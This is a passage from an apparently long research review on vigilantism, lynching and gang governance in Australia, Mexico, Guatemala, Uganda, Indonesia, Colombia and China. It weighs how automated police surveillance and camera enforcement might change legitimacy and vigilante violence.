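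People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes or share personal data for his tool. Neither the tool's purpose nor the agency's lack of expertise made an overall difference. But average support for both plans was slightly below the neutral point of 3, at 2.84 for the sheriff's and 2.76 for the FBI's.

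The gap depended heavily on party, so it may not show that centralised control would reduce the legitimacy of AI enforcement. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted him slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so politics may explain the result better than distance does. Every version of the story also involved AI, so we can't tell whether people distrust the FBI's use of AI or the FBI in general.

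The nearest comparison to automated enforcement comes from Australia, where software searches camera images for drivers using their phones and a person checks the flagged images before a fine goes out. In 2022 these cameras led to 312,945 fines, against 49,397 from police officers. In *Camera or cop*, Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 292 drivers to imagine being fined each way and rate how they expected it to go. On a five-point scale, drivers gave police officers 4.12 for fairness and cameras 3.87, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also had more confidence that an officer would decide correctly. The largest gap, about a third of a standard deviation, was in respect. Drivers saw no difference in trustworthy motives or in the chance to give their views.

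These differences are modest, and drivers thought both methods would probably be fair. They were mostly guessing, since only six had ever received a fine for phone use from an officer and three from a camera. The survey therefore shows what people expect of cameras, which may change once they are fined. Truelove and colleagues also recruited the drivers largely through social media and universities.

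Truelove and colleagues also interviewed 26 police officers in Queensland, who said that they let drivers explain themselves. One driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died. When the officer asked for her name and the hospital, the driver gave up and told him to write the ticket. A camera cannot question a driver this way. But several officers said that they never let anyone off with a warning for using a phone, so drivers may get a hearing that rarely changes the outcome. Being heard could still matter to them. In an earlier British study that Truelove and colleagues cite, drivers thought speed cameras were unfair because they treated everyone alike, whatever their circumstances.

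A large Queensland trial suggests that better communication can supply some of the courtesy that automated enforcement lacks. The traffic authorities sent some speeding drivers a letter based on the principles of procedural justice. Drivers over 25 who received it were 11% less likely to commit another speeding offence in the next year. This is better evidence than the ratings of imaginary fines because it records what people did.

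### From distrust of machines to violence

In Australia, cameras scored worse than officers on respect and listening, but in Lahore respectful treatment hardly predicted support for vigilantes. Corruption did predict it, and automation might reduce corruption because cameras don't take bribes, though the people who check their pictures might. In another Lahore survey that Tankebe and Asif cite, 65% of people had paid an officer to avoid arrest. Where bribery is that common, cameras could make the police more legitimate even if drivers found the cameras impersonal.

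The two bodies of research also concern different people. Drivers who imagine being fined judge how the police would treat them as offenders, whereas supporters of vigilantes are usually thinking about how the police treat somebody else. They may not mind if an automated system gives a burglar no chance to explain himself. The drivers' resentment is more relevant to resistance to enforcement, such as attacks on cameras, than to support for vigilantism.

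The combined effect would be small even if both relationships were causal and concerned the same people. In Lahore, a fall of one standard deviation in ratings of respectful treatment was associated with a rise of 0.07 standard deviations in support for vigilantism. If automation lowered those ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, roughly the gap between officers and cameras in Australia, support for vigilantism would rise by 0.024 standard deviations, or about 0.02 points on the five-point scale. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from very different places.

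The direction of the relationship between automation and vigilantism is also uncertain. Even if legitimacy correlates with both automation and support for vigilantism, those correlations determine the direction only when their squares add up to more than one. In Lahore, the strongest correlation with support was −0.34, for lawfulness, and its square is about 0.12. The correlation between automation and lawfulness would therefore have to exceed 0.94, far higher than any in these surveys. Cameras could, for example, make people like the police less and still reduce vigilantism, because would-be vigilantes fear being identified.

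No study has measured both steps in the same people, and the surveys on vigilantism are only correlational. People who already see the police as legitimate may remember their conduct more favourably, and angry victims may turn against the police and towards vigilantes at the same time. Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues (2019) examined reverse causality in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, after the criminologists Nagin and Telep criticised the theory's causal assumptions.

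Vignette experiments, which use short fictional stories as Hobson and Schiff did, are meant to solve this problem, but they have their own weaknesses. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024) reviewed such experiments in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*. Changing several elements of fair treatment together had reasonably consistent effects on attitudes, while changing a single element, such as the chance to speak, had mixed effects. They also warn against comparing only extremes, because a very polite officer will look good beside a very rude one, but most real encounters fall somewhere in between.

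A story can also change readers' beliefs in ways its author did not intend. Readers told that an officer was polite may assume that he is better trained, or that the driver was also polite. Nivette and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about features that the change in wording should not have affected. If the answers differ between versions, something besides fairness may explain the result. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) applied such tests to a fictional traffic stop, with a representative sample of 2,003 American adults. Better treatment was associated with greater legitimacy but not with greater willingness to comply, and the placebo tests and written answers further weakened the causal claims. Some respondents said they would obey an officer they disagreed with because they feared for their safety.

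The same objection applies to comparisons between officers and cameras. Officers in the Australian interviews worried that drivers saw the cameras as a way to raise revenue. A driver who rates a camera as unfair may be objecting to the government's motives rather than to the absence of a human, and bringing back an officer would not resolve that complaint. All of these ratings of police technology also date from 2020 to 2022, and opinion can shift, as it has on licence plate readers in the United States.

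Field trials avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. In an Australian trial, officers who followed a procedural justice script at traffic stops raised drivers' trust in the police. A similar Scottish trial found no effect on general trust or legitimacy, possibly because officers had not carried it out as planned. *Truly free consent?* reanalysed the Scottish data and separated the sense that obeying is right from feeling obliged for other reasons, such as having no real choice. Only the sense that obeying is right responded to how fairly the police behaved, and it influenced cooperation and compliance with traffic law. This supports a narrower version of Tyler's theory. It also means that a government could mistake resignation for legitimacy if its surveys asked only whether people felt they had to obey.

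None of these studies counted beatings or killings, and Tankebe and Asif caution that attitudes do not always lead to behaviour. The Monrovia policing trial, unusually, recorded both, and approval of mob violence fell along with the violence itself.

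## Mexico, Guatemala, Uganda and Indonesia: vigilantes alongside the police

Researchers have counted vigilante attacks in Mexico, Guatemala and Indonesia, and the results differ. Lynchings in Guatemala were rarer where residents had more police stations, but attacks in Indonesia were more common where there were more police posts. The Indonesian pattern is hard to explain if vigilantes simply fill gaps left by the police, unless the police had gone where attacks were already happening.

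### Filling the gap

Between 2012 and 2015, more than 20,000 rural Mexicans took up arms against drug cartels in groups called *autodefensas*, or self-defence forces. Many handed suspected cartel members to the authorities, but some held their own trials or executed their captives, and more than 100 people died in the violence. In *Mexico’s Armed Vigilante Movements (2012–2015)*, Trevizo (2022) used news reports to count 125 actions by these groups, such as armed roadblocks and shoot-outs. She then looked for conditions that predicted these actions across Mexico's 32 states over the four years.

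Trevizo's main model compares states within the same region and adjusts for the year. Vigilantes were more active where homicide rates were higher, incomes were more unequal and fewer people thought the state police were effective. The number of state police per head made no detectable difference. Because newspapers miss some events, she reports only the direction of each relationship and whether it is statistically significant.

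The homicide result contradicts three earlier studies, by Phillips (2017), Ley and colleagues (2019), and Pérez-Armendáriz and Duquette-Rury (2021), which found no link between a municipality's murder rate and the presence of vigilante groups there. Trevizo objects that these studies covered only one year of the movement and looked at too small an area, since murders elsewhere in a state also frighten people. The two later studies also reused Phillips's data on vigilante groups, so the three are not fully independent.

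Her objection is reasonable, but her evidence on homicide is fairly weak. In a simpler model that averages the four years, only opinion of the police predicted vigilante activity. Most of the activity took place in two neighbouring states, Michoacán and Guerrero, so something else those states had in common could explain part of the result. She also couldn't compare each state with itself over time, because most states had no vigilante actions. Chihuahua had one of the worst murder rates in the country but no sustained vigilante movement. Trevizo attributes this to falling inequality and to federal support, which strengthened the local police while Ciudad Juárez was purging its force of criminals.

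She interprets the movement as a response to low state capacity, but Michoacán's problem was more police corruption than a lack of police. The Knights Templar cartel had members in mayors' offices, city councils and local police forces, and demanded that three-quarters of the state's mayors hand over 30% of their municipal budgets. It isn't clear that more officers would have helped, which may be why the number of police didn't matter. Police controlled by the cartel could also have used cameras to find its enemies.

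The cartel taxed businesses under threat of arson, so ranchers, fruit exporters and shopkeepers paid for the vigilantes' weapons and some of their patrols. Trevizo argues that inequality helped militias form because it produced both people who could afford to pay for one and people poor enough to accept the work.

In Guatemala, more police stations were associated with fewer lynchings. In *State Absenteeism*, Angell (2025) recorded whether a crowd had publicly killed an alleged offender in each of 325 municipalities in each year from 2004 to 2017. This happened in about 5% of municipality-years. In her model, going from no police station to one per 10,000 residents lowers the chance of a lynching in a given year by 4.6 percentage points. In a separate model, the same change reduces the number of lynchings by 58%.

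An increase of one station per 10,000 residents is large, however. In 2019, Guatemala had about 660 stations, substations and posts for 17 million people, or roughly 0.4 per 10,000. A town of 50,000 with no station would need five to match the change in the model.

Other theories trace Guatemalan lynchings to the civil war of 1960 to 1996 or to Indigenous custom. Angell found that wartime massacres did not significantly predict lynchings. Municipalities with an Indigenous majority had more lynchings, but a separate dataset suggests that attacks by Indigenous communities are more likely to be fatal, rather than more frequent. She argues that both theories overlook where the government chooses to put its police. She uses "state absenteeism" to mean that a government withholds services from places that need them while supplying places that need them less. A government can do this even when it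 has the capacity to do better.

The government opened 120 stations during the period, 34 of them in Guatemala City. Outside the capital, it placed 20 in municipalities with below-average crime. Of the 83 municipalities where crime was high for at least half the period, fewer than a third received a station. Angell acknowledges that these figures do not show what the government intended.

She also can't rule out that lynchings influenced where the stations went. Without her statistical adjustments, the difference is small. Lynchings occurred in 6% of cases where a municipality had no station and 5% of cases where it had at least one. Eighteen municipalities received their first station during these years. Five had lynchings only before it opened, while four had lynchings afterwards. This isn't much of a pattern, and because lynchings are rare, a town that has had one will usually go several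 years without another even without a new station.

What police do when they arrive may matter more than the number of stations. In the separate dataset of lynchings across Latin America, police in Guatemala almost never arrest the attackers and almost always arrest their target, but they usually prevent the violence from starting or getting worse. Angell concludes that police may stop attacks from becoming fatal without deterring anyone through the threat of arrest. This mechanism differs from the fear of prison that Wilke found in South Africa, and it is harder to automate because somebody has to pull the victim out of the crowd.

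### Sharing the work

In *Vigilantes and the State*, Tapscott found vigilantes and police working side by side in northern Uganda, which should have been an easy case for the theory that vigilantes fill gaps in policing. The region had been through a twenty-year insurgency, and the police only returned in significant numbers after 2006. Tapscott drew on more than 300 interviews and a 2015 survey of 1,551 households. About 88% of respondents said their village had vigilantes, and 80% said police were present.

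The survey also asked about the army, elected village leaders and traditional authorities. For each additional kind of authority they reported, including the police, people were 9.4 percentage points more likely to also report vigilantes. People who found all the authorities around them helpful were about 48 percentage points more likely to find the vigilantes helpful than people who found none of the authorities helpful.

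Tapscott explains this as a division of labour. British colonial rulers designed the police to control the population, and the force still concentrates on serious crime and political dissent. Vigilantes are often underemployed men recruited by village leaders. They deal with petty theft, straying livestock and accusations of witchcraft, usually for no pay or for a tip of less than a dollar. They deliver persistent offenders to the police, who can lock them up far from the village. The police take vigilantes on night patrols as extra manpower, sometimes putting them at the front, unarmed, in places where nobody knows them.

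The police also set limits on the vigilantes' violence. One group proudly told Tapscott that they had stopped a man from beating his wife. A few weeks later, the police arrested two of them for "over-beating" the husband. A local official told her that even an angry crowd remembers the police, and drags the suspect towards them while beating him.

The interviews are better evidence for this arrangement than the survey. The survey used a local term for "peacekeepers" that covers informal village watches as well as organised groups that cane people, so more peacekeepers doesn't necessarily mean more beatings. People who trust authority in general may also rate everyone as helpful, and residents of the same village often disagreed about whether it had vigilantes at all. The results suggest that a police presence doesn't necessarily drive vigilantes out, but they don't establish that it increases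 the violence.

### How officers come to tolerate lynching

Indonesia provides stronger evidence that it might. *Leveraging the Leviathan* (Jaffrey, 2019) uses a database of violence that Jaffrey helped build. Covering provinces with about half of the country's population, the database recorded 33,262 victims of vigilante attacks between 2005 and 2014, of whom 1,605 died. Meanwhile, the number of local police posts grew from 4,000 in 1998 to more than 9,000 in 2014.

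Jaffrey studies how people get away with punishing suspects themselves, while most researchers study why they want to. Since a lynching usually has many witnesses, the attackers risk prosecution and revenge from the victim's relatives. She argues that vigilantism becomes widespread when local police officers can protect attackers from both.

Her explanation begins with Suharto, whose authoritarian government fell in 1998. His regime relied on neighbourhood leaders to watch residents and report dissidents, and could dismiss leaders who refused. The state lost this power under democracy, but the police still needed the leaders' help against terrorism and ethnic violence. The police therefore assigned individual low-ranking officers to villages and urban neighbourhoods, where they had to win that help themselves.

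These officers' careers depend on residents' cooperation. A neighbourhood leader can tell them who is renting a room, has to be present when they search a house, and can talk young men out of joining a protest. The officers have little to offer in return. They earn between $100 and $250 a month, often have to find their own money for petrol, and can't win cooperation by solving crimes because their stations lack the money to investigate. But they can do residents personal favours, and a particularly valuable one is to protect them after they have beaten or killed a suspect. An officer may discourage an investigation, persuade the dead man's family not to press charges, or call in other police if the family plans revenge.

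In June 2017, residents of Lajut, a village on the island of Lombok, caught a man they accused of stealing a goat. The local leader who directed the lynching told Jaffrey he had phoned the police while his men were interrogating the suspect. By his account, the officer told him to call back when the man was dead, so he ordered his men to "finish him". Nobody filed charges. The leader described this with another policeman sitting next to him, and added that if superiors questioned the village's officer about such a killing, the officer could say he hadn't reached the scene in time.

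Officers give this protection selectively, because they don't want a scandal or an ethnic conflict, and they can withdraw it afterwards. In Bekasi, near Jakarta, a participant told Jaffrey that officials and police had approved a plan for residents to fight a motorcycle gang, and that the police had authorised bamboo spears and small knives. The residents chased the gang across a bridge into another police district. One alleged gang member died there, and eight teenagers went on trial.

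Officers can also misjudge the risk. In 2015, villagers in Lampung province attacked two alleged motorbike thieves from another ethnic group, killing one on the spot. The local police chief tried to settle the matter with compensation and took the village secretary to visit the dead man's family. A crowd there beat the secretary to death. Nine people received maximum sentences for killing him, but the police never investigated the original lynching.

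### Does tolerance lead to more violence?

Across 245 Indonesian districts, those with more police posts had more victims of vigilantism. With other conditions held constant, Jaffrey's model predicts about 10 victims a year at the density of police posts in the city of Malang and 35 at the density in Central Jakarta, where it is a little over twice as high. Attacks were also more common where police shot more suspects, so harsh policing doesn't seem to have satisfied people who wanted offenders punished. Richer districts had more attacks too, which fits Jaffrey's theory because richer residents can do more for an underfunded officer, although they also have more to steal.

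The link with police posts might arise because posts are placed where there is already more violence, or because newspapers, the main source of the data, report a larger share of attacks where there are police. Jaffrey repeated the analysis using only deaths, which newspapers report more consistently, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. She also found a link in the same direction when she used the number of police posts to predict violence three years later. This makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because violent districts often stay violent.

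A test in Greater Jakarta comes closer to the mechanism. If people learn from their neighbours what the police will tolerate, a lynching near a police post should encourage them more than one where there are no police. Jaffrey mapped attacks across 1,499 small administrative areas, which she calls hamlets, in two-year periods. When a neighbouring hamlet without a police post had an attack, the odds of an attack in the hamlet itself were 1.98 times as high. When the neighbour did have a post, they were 4.16 times as high. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

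But these figures compare attacks within the same two years, so they don't show which hamlet acted first. Crowded areas may also have more thieves, more police posts and more lynchings for unrelated reasons. Hamlets' own histories also fit the theory poorly. Residents who have already got away with a lynching have the best evidence that they can do so again, yet past attacks in a hamlet did not predict later ones. Jaffrey's interviews are therefore better evidence of how officers grant impunity than her statistics are of how much violence that impunity causes.

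In a later article, which Staniland (2023) quotes in *Jaffrey on vigilantism*, Jaffrey presents her argument about impunity as a complement to other researchers' work on motives. People still need a reason to be angry with a suspect. Her theory is meant to explain why they beat him instead of shaming him in public or driving him out of the neighbourhood.

Police stations were associated with fewer lynchings in Guatemala, whereas police posts appear to have encouraged them in Indonesia, and the reason for the difference is not obvious. Impunity alone can't explain it, because Guatemalan police rarely arrest vigilantes either. But they often interrupt attacks, while the officer in Lajut reportedly chose to wait. Jaffrey also limits her theory to states that have long depended on neighbourhood groups for security work, as Indonesia has. People's expectations of the police may also explain part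 of the difference. Wilke's alarms seem to have deterred people who came to believe that officers would act against a mob. The vigilantes in Lajut knew their local police well and had learned not to expect this of them.

### Violence that officials can disown

Some officials arrange the violence themselves. Tapscott cites Ong's (2018) example of Chinese local governments that hire thugs and choose whom they attack. In Indonesia, by contrast, officers usually protect residents who had their own reasons to attack someone.

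Tapscott also cites research on Kenya, where a vigilante group called the Mungiki supported powerful politicians and in return took over profitable taxi routes without police interference. In Uganda, the government used local defence units, legal auxiliaries to the army, to enforce a coronavirus lockdown. When communities condemned them for beating people indiscriminately, the government called for the units' members to be arrested. Unpaid village vigilantes are even easier to disown, because the government has no duty to train, pay or equip them.

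### What a complete record could change

None of these studies involved automated enforcement, so its effect on official tolerance can only be inferred. A system that recorded every attack and opened a case without waiting for an officer could end much of the tolerance Jaffrey describes. An officer could no longer claim that he had arrived too late if the record included a phone call telling him to hurry. Sensors might also remove his reason for protecting vigilantes. If sensors showed the police who had moved into a boarding house, he would need less help from neighbourhood leaders and owe them fewer favours.

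But in Lampung, someone sent the victim's family a video of the lynching, and the police still did not investigate. Surveillance can also protect the attackers. Near Jakarta, residents burned a man to death. His mother told Jaffrey that police officers came to her home with Facebook messages in which her youngest son had threatened revenge, and warned her that he would end up like his brother if he didn't stop.

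Automation could also move the decision to tolerate violence from local officers to whoever controls the system. Indonesian officers make these bargains one neighbourhood at a time, and the bargains can collapse after a public scandal or stop applying when vigilantes cross a bridge into the next police district. A central rule to ignore attacks on an unpopular minority would apply everywhere, and attackers could rely on it more safely than on a friendly policeman. Some national leaders might want such a rule, since Jaffrey reports that senior Indonesian officials have praised vigilantes as a "national asset". Hired thugs would also remain useful to officials, as long as the system did not identify them.

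## Medellín: gangs that govern more where the state is closer

Governments often send police where there is already trouble, which makes the Indonesian and Guatemalan figures hard to interpret. Medellín, Colombia, offers a cleaner comparison. In 1987 the city council redrew its administrative borders, leaving some street blocks closer to the police than neighbouring blocks, for reasons that seem unrelated to gangs. Three decades later, gangs governed more on the closer blocks. Blattman and colleagues published this result in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, along with the finished version of their model, which treats gangs and the state as rival suppliers of order.

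### Rules, fines and "vaccines"

Medellín has more than 350 neighbourhood gangs, known as *combos*, and almost every poor or middle-income neighbourhood has one. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members and controls a few square blocks. It makes most of its money by selling cocaine and marijuana on corners where no other gang may sell.

Most combos also do some governing. They break up fights, collect debts, punish thieves and settle quarrels between neighbours, and some will drive an abusive husband out of the area. A community leader told Blattman and colleagues that someone who steals a neighbour's plants has to return or replace them and pay the gang a fine. Another said that couples who fight face "a kind of trial". Researchers call it criminal governance when a criminal organisation imposes rules on how people behave. Using a survey of 18 countries, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues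 (2025) estimate in *Criminal Governance in Latin America* that 77 to 101 million people live with it.

Many combos charge a weekly security fee, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median payment is about $1 for households and $2, or roughly 3% of profits, for businesses. Although 85% of people said their local combo charged the fee, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they had been charged themselves. About half expected threats or an assault if they refused to pay, while the others thought the gang would just stop protecting them. Forty-six percent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its combo.

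These figures come from a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, who also reported how often the state and the combo responded to 17 kinds of problem, including robberies, unpaid debts and noisy neighbours. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34. In 31% of neighbourhoods, the combo responded more often than the state.

This index of gang rule does not measure violence. A combo scores the same whether it persuades two drunks to go home or beats them, and Blattman and colleagues did not count beatings or killings.

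### The 1987 borders

In 1987, Medellín's council divided the city's six administrative areas into 16 *comunas*, creating 13 new borders. Police stations and the city offices that settle disputes serve only their own comuna, so people on one side of a new border could be further from their assigned offices than their neighbours across it were from theirs. The borders didn't affect access to schools or clinics, which anyone in the city could use.

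Being close to the police mattered more as the city spent more on security. Medellín had 1.4 police officers per 1,000 residents in 1983 and 3.6 in 2017. Over roughly the same period, the city's own security budget grew from about $2 per resident to more than $50.

Blattman and colleagues compared about 570 pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of a new border. In the median pair, the border sent one block to offices about 400 metres further away, while the other kept the closer ones. They tested whether larger differences in distance went with larger differences in gang rule, adjusting for each block's earlier characteristics and its position along the border.

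| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Average | Change per 100 metres closer to the state | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the state responds | 0.41 | +0.011 | 0.186 |
| How often the gang responds | 0.32 | +0.019 | 0.027 |
| Accessibility of the state | 0.42 | +0.012 | 0.050 |
| Accessibility of the gang | 0.54 | +0.023 | 0.024 |
| Legitimacy of the state | 0.58 | +0.001 | 0.883 |
| Legitimacy of the gang | 0.42 | +0.005 | 0.749 |

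Accessibility combines how easy it is to contact each side and how fast it comes. Legitimacy combines trust, satisfaction and perceived fairness.

On blocks 400 metres closer to the state, residents reported 23% more gang rule and found the gang 17% more accessible. The state's gains were smaller, roughly 11% for responding to problems and 12% for accessibility, and only the second was statistically significant. The difference between the gang's gains and the state's could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that gangs gained more. But gangs did not lose ground, which they should have if state and private enforcement were simply substitutes, as the South African alarm experiment partly suggested.

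The comparison is valid only if the council did not draw its borders around gang territories. Nobody can check this directly, because no block-level gang records exist from before 2019. The paired blocks were similar in most other respects, and when Blattman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,500 sets of imaginary pairings, few produced an effect as large as the real one. In one check, however, they matched each block with the nearest one across any new border, and the estimate for gang rule fell from 0.019 to 0.013 and was no longer significant.

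A more serious limitation is that the same combo often controls both blocks in a pair. A gang with a fixed number of men might shift some of their time from the side farther from the police to the nearer side. This would appear in the data as more gang rule near the state, even if the gang governed no more overall. The effect remains when the quarter of blocks closest to the border is excluded, but we still can't infer from the study what would happen if policing expanded everywhere at once.

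The survey of 18 countries avoids this problem because it covers places far apart. Among people who said criminal groups were present where they lived, those in areas with more state presence were more likely to say the groups also governed. But this is only a correlation. Uribe and colleagues point out that economic growth could attract both governments and governing gangs, or that governments might expand where gangs already rule.

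### Why a gang would govern more

Several combo leaders said fees were not their main reason for governing. Disorder brings police into the neighbourhood, and police scare off drug buyers, demand bribes and seize drugs. Combos are especially keen to avoid murders, which bring in specialised outside units that they can't easily bribe or intimidate. Some leaders also said they enjoyed the status or felt a duty to their neighbours.

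The model puts the drug motive into algebra. Let *g* be the amount of order the gang supplies and *s* the amount the state supplies. The more order residents already have from either, the less they will pay the gang for another unit:

price = *a* − β*g* − γ*s*

Here *a* is the price when nobody supplies any order, β is how much the gang's own supply lowers the price, and γ is how much the state's supply lowers it. If each unit costs the gang *c* to supply, its profit from protection is (*a* − β*g* − γ*s* − *c*) × *g*. Profit is highest when:

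*g* = (*a* − *c* − γ*s*) / 2β

In this version, an extra unit of state presence always reduces gang rule, by γ/2β. The two are substitutes.

Now suppose the gang could earn π from drugs if it had complete control of the block. In the simplest version of the model, the gang keeps a share of this income equal to *g*/(*g* + *s*). Its best choice of *g* then satisfies:

*a* − *c* − 2β*g* − γ*s* + π*s*/(*g* + *s*)² = 0

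The last term is the drug income that the gang saves by supplying a little more order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* − *c* is 10, β is 1, γ is 0.5, and state presence doubles from 1 to 2.

| Potential drug income (π) | Gang rule when *s* = 1 | Gang rule when *s* = 2 | Effect of more state presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 4.50 | Gang governs less |
| 40 | 5.26 | 5.26 | No change |
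| 100 | 5.82 | 6.05 | Gang governs more |

When the state doubles its presence, a gang with no drug income loses customers to the state and governs less. If the gang has a potential drug income of 100, the doubling still lowers the price of protection by 0.5. But if the gang is supplying 5.82 units of protection, the drug income it saves by supplying one more unit rises from about 2.15 to 3.27. That gain of 1.12 outweighs the lower price, so the gang governs more. It is still worse off, because it keeps 75% of the potential drug income instead of 85%.

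A large enough state would still reduce gang rule, which would fall to 4.79 if *s* rose to 10 in the same example. Blattman and colleagues suggest that this is why combos govern little in rich neighbourhoods, where the state has long been strong, despite the high potential drug profits there. They expect gang rule to be most common under "semi-strong" states, which can threaten gangs but can't eliminate them.

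In this version of the model, more state presence can increase gang rule only where the gang already governs more than the state. This doesn't quite fit the survey, in which the state responded more often than the combo in most neighbourhoods. But the survey's scale isn't the same as the quantities in the model, and the balance may have been different when combos began governing in the early 2000s.

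### Drug profits and loyalty

If gangs govern to protect drug income, they should respond most strongly to the state in places where drugs are most profitable. To test this, Blattman and colleagues predicted each block's drug profits from older characteristics, especially its distance from richer neighbourhoods. They didn't rely on the locations of today's drug markets because most of those markets appeared after the borders changed, and gang rule may have influenced where they opened.

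The results largely fit the prediction. Where predicted profits were average, being 100 metres closer to the state raised gang rule by 0.017. Each standard deviation of higher predicted profits added 0.010 to this effect (p = 0.039), so it was close to zero on blocks two standard deviations below average and about 0.037 on blocks two standard deviations above. But the drug motive does not explain why combos near the state were easier to reach whether or not drugs were profitable there.

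Economic growth could also explain the 23% rise in gang rule, but Blattman and colleagues judged the economic differences between blocks too small to account for it. Blocks closer to the state had more businesses nearby, but other measures of prosperity were mixed.

The survey gives little support to the gang leaders' belief that governing earned them residents' loyalty. In areas with high predicted drug profits, both the state and the combo had lower legitimacy closer to the state, even though the combo governed more there. In areas with low predicted profits, both had higher legitimacy closer to the state. These opposite effects explain why the averages in the table are close to zero.

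Residents often told the researchers how much they disliked the drug corners, though without the services they might have liked the gangs even less. The other motive the leaders gave was to keep the streets quiet so that police had no reason to come. Blattman and colleagues consider this the most plausible explanation, but they couldn't test it directly because they had no data on where police went or when.

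### More city services, but no extra police

*State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in the same city that increased the state's presence without adding police. The researchers and the mayor's office chose 80 small areas of up to ten blocks and assigned a full-time liaison officer to each of 40 selected at random, between April 2018 and December 2019. The officers organised meetings, helped residents resolve disputes and passed their complaints to the city. These areas had one liaison for every nine blocks, compared with the usual one for about 540.

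The programme had no measurable effect on how often combos responded to problems or on their legitimacy. *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin*, a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL, concludes that governments may struggle to reduce gang rule just by governing more and better.

The researchers had expected the gangs to lose ground. Two-thirds of the liaisons said their local combo never interfered with them, and most of the others said it only kept watch. A liaison who gets a playground repaired doesn't threaten drug income. Combos told the researchers that their main concern was the police, who raid drug corners and make arrests.

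This result fits the border study but supports it only weakly, because the experiment never varied the amount of policing. The model predicts that extra state services should reduce gang rule when drug income is not threatened, but they did not. One reason may be that residents wanted more order than the state and the combo could together supply, so the combo lost no customers. Another possible reason is that many residents barely noticed the programme. One liaison gathered more than 60 people for a meeting with city officials, and no officials came.

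The programme did better in areas where the state was already relatively strong. Reported crime there fell by about 40% and the state gained legitimacy, but the combos kept governing as before. Reported homicides rose across the areas that received the programme, but Blattman and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because they tested many outcomes.

### What automated detection could change

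The mechanism in the border study depends on police responding to disorder, because a gang gains from keeping the peace only if a peaceful street is less likely to be raided. One combo member said that the police station was opposite his group's headquarters and that officers knew where the drug corners were and who worked there. He said that "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us and let us work." These officers already had the information a camera would give them. Other officers take money from combos to leave them alone, as long as no serious disorder draws in outside units.

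Constant detection would remove the gang's incentive only if the police acted on it however quiet the street was. Suppose a system identified every drug sale and arrests always followed. The share of drug income the gang kept would then no longer depend on how well it governed, so the last term would drop out of its decision. Even with a potential drug income of 100, doubling state presence would lower gang rule from 4.75 to 4.50, as it does when there is no drug income.

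A partly automated system could have the opposite effect. If cameras found every drug corner but police could raid only a few, they might start with the most disorderly neighbourhoods. Each gang would then have even more reason to keep its own streets quiet.

*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) examines 448 cameras that Medellín installed between 2013 and 2015. Reported crime fell by 19% within their view, although the city hired no extra operators and each one had to watch 69 cameras instead of 32. Arrests did not clearly change, so the cameras probably worked by making offenders afraid of being caught. If the cameras kept thieves out of a neighbourhood, its combo would have had fewer to punish. But combos might themselves have kept thieves away from the cameras to avoid attracting police. The study did not measure gang rule or drug sales,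 so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The city's surveillance has since improved, and much of its reported success is against theft, which combos also punish. El Colombiano's *Cámaras y tecnología del 123 han permitido ubicar a 943 presuntos delincuentes* (2026) reports that cameras and the emergency-line system had helped find 943 suspects and recover 1,263 stolen motorcycles and 253 cars by early September 2026. Semana's *Cámaras, drones e inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the mayor now plans a security command centre with drones and AI. Faster recovery of stolen motorcycles might draw residents away from the combos, but using the centre to plan drug raids could give the combos another reason to govern.

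Even if automation reduced gang rule, violence might not fall. In the survey of 18 countries, people who said criminal groups governed their area were less likely to say those groups used violence or extortion. They may not have counted a beating as violence if they thought the victim deserved it. But Blattman and colleagues also point to El Salvador, where gangs had almost no retail drug trade to protect, provided little order and extorted residents heavily. They warn that cutting drug income in Medellín could make its combos more abusive too. An automated crackdown on drug sales would carry the same risk, and if extortion replaced those sales, it could be harder to detect, since a camera can't easily distinguish a weekly *vacuna* from any other small payment between neighbours.

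## China: facial recognition, health codes and unrest

Police in China have bought software that monitors camera footage and matches faces to names. In Medellín, by contrast, each operator had 69 cameras to watch, so nobody can have seen much of what they recorded. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of facial recognition's effect on unrest, found that conditions that usually set off unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more of the software.

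The study measures political unrest, which includes peaceful protest, and has no data on vigilantes. A fall in unrest could therefore mean that the police prevented violence or that they frightened people out of protesting.

### Measuring unrest

Beraja and colleagues took their data on unrest from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. GDELT recorded 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, in three categories. Protests include demonstrations and hunger strikes, demands include calls for material aid or a new policy, and threats include threats to boycott. None of these has to involve violence. In the average prefecture, the level of government below a province, a quarter of the events were protests and 45% were threats.

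The Chinese state controls its media, so some events are probably missing from the data. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar to theirs. Their main results also hold for each category of event separately, even though censors presumably care more about protests than about demands for aid.

To measure purchases of the technology, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with 7,837 facial recognition firms. Police and other public security agencies made 28,023 of these purchases. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

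### Why the study needed the weather

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison of prefectures would therefore tend to find the most AI where there was the most unrest, and AI might seem to cause unrest even if it reduced unrest. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the number of police posts in Indonesia.

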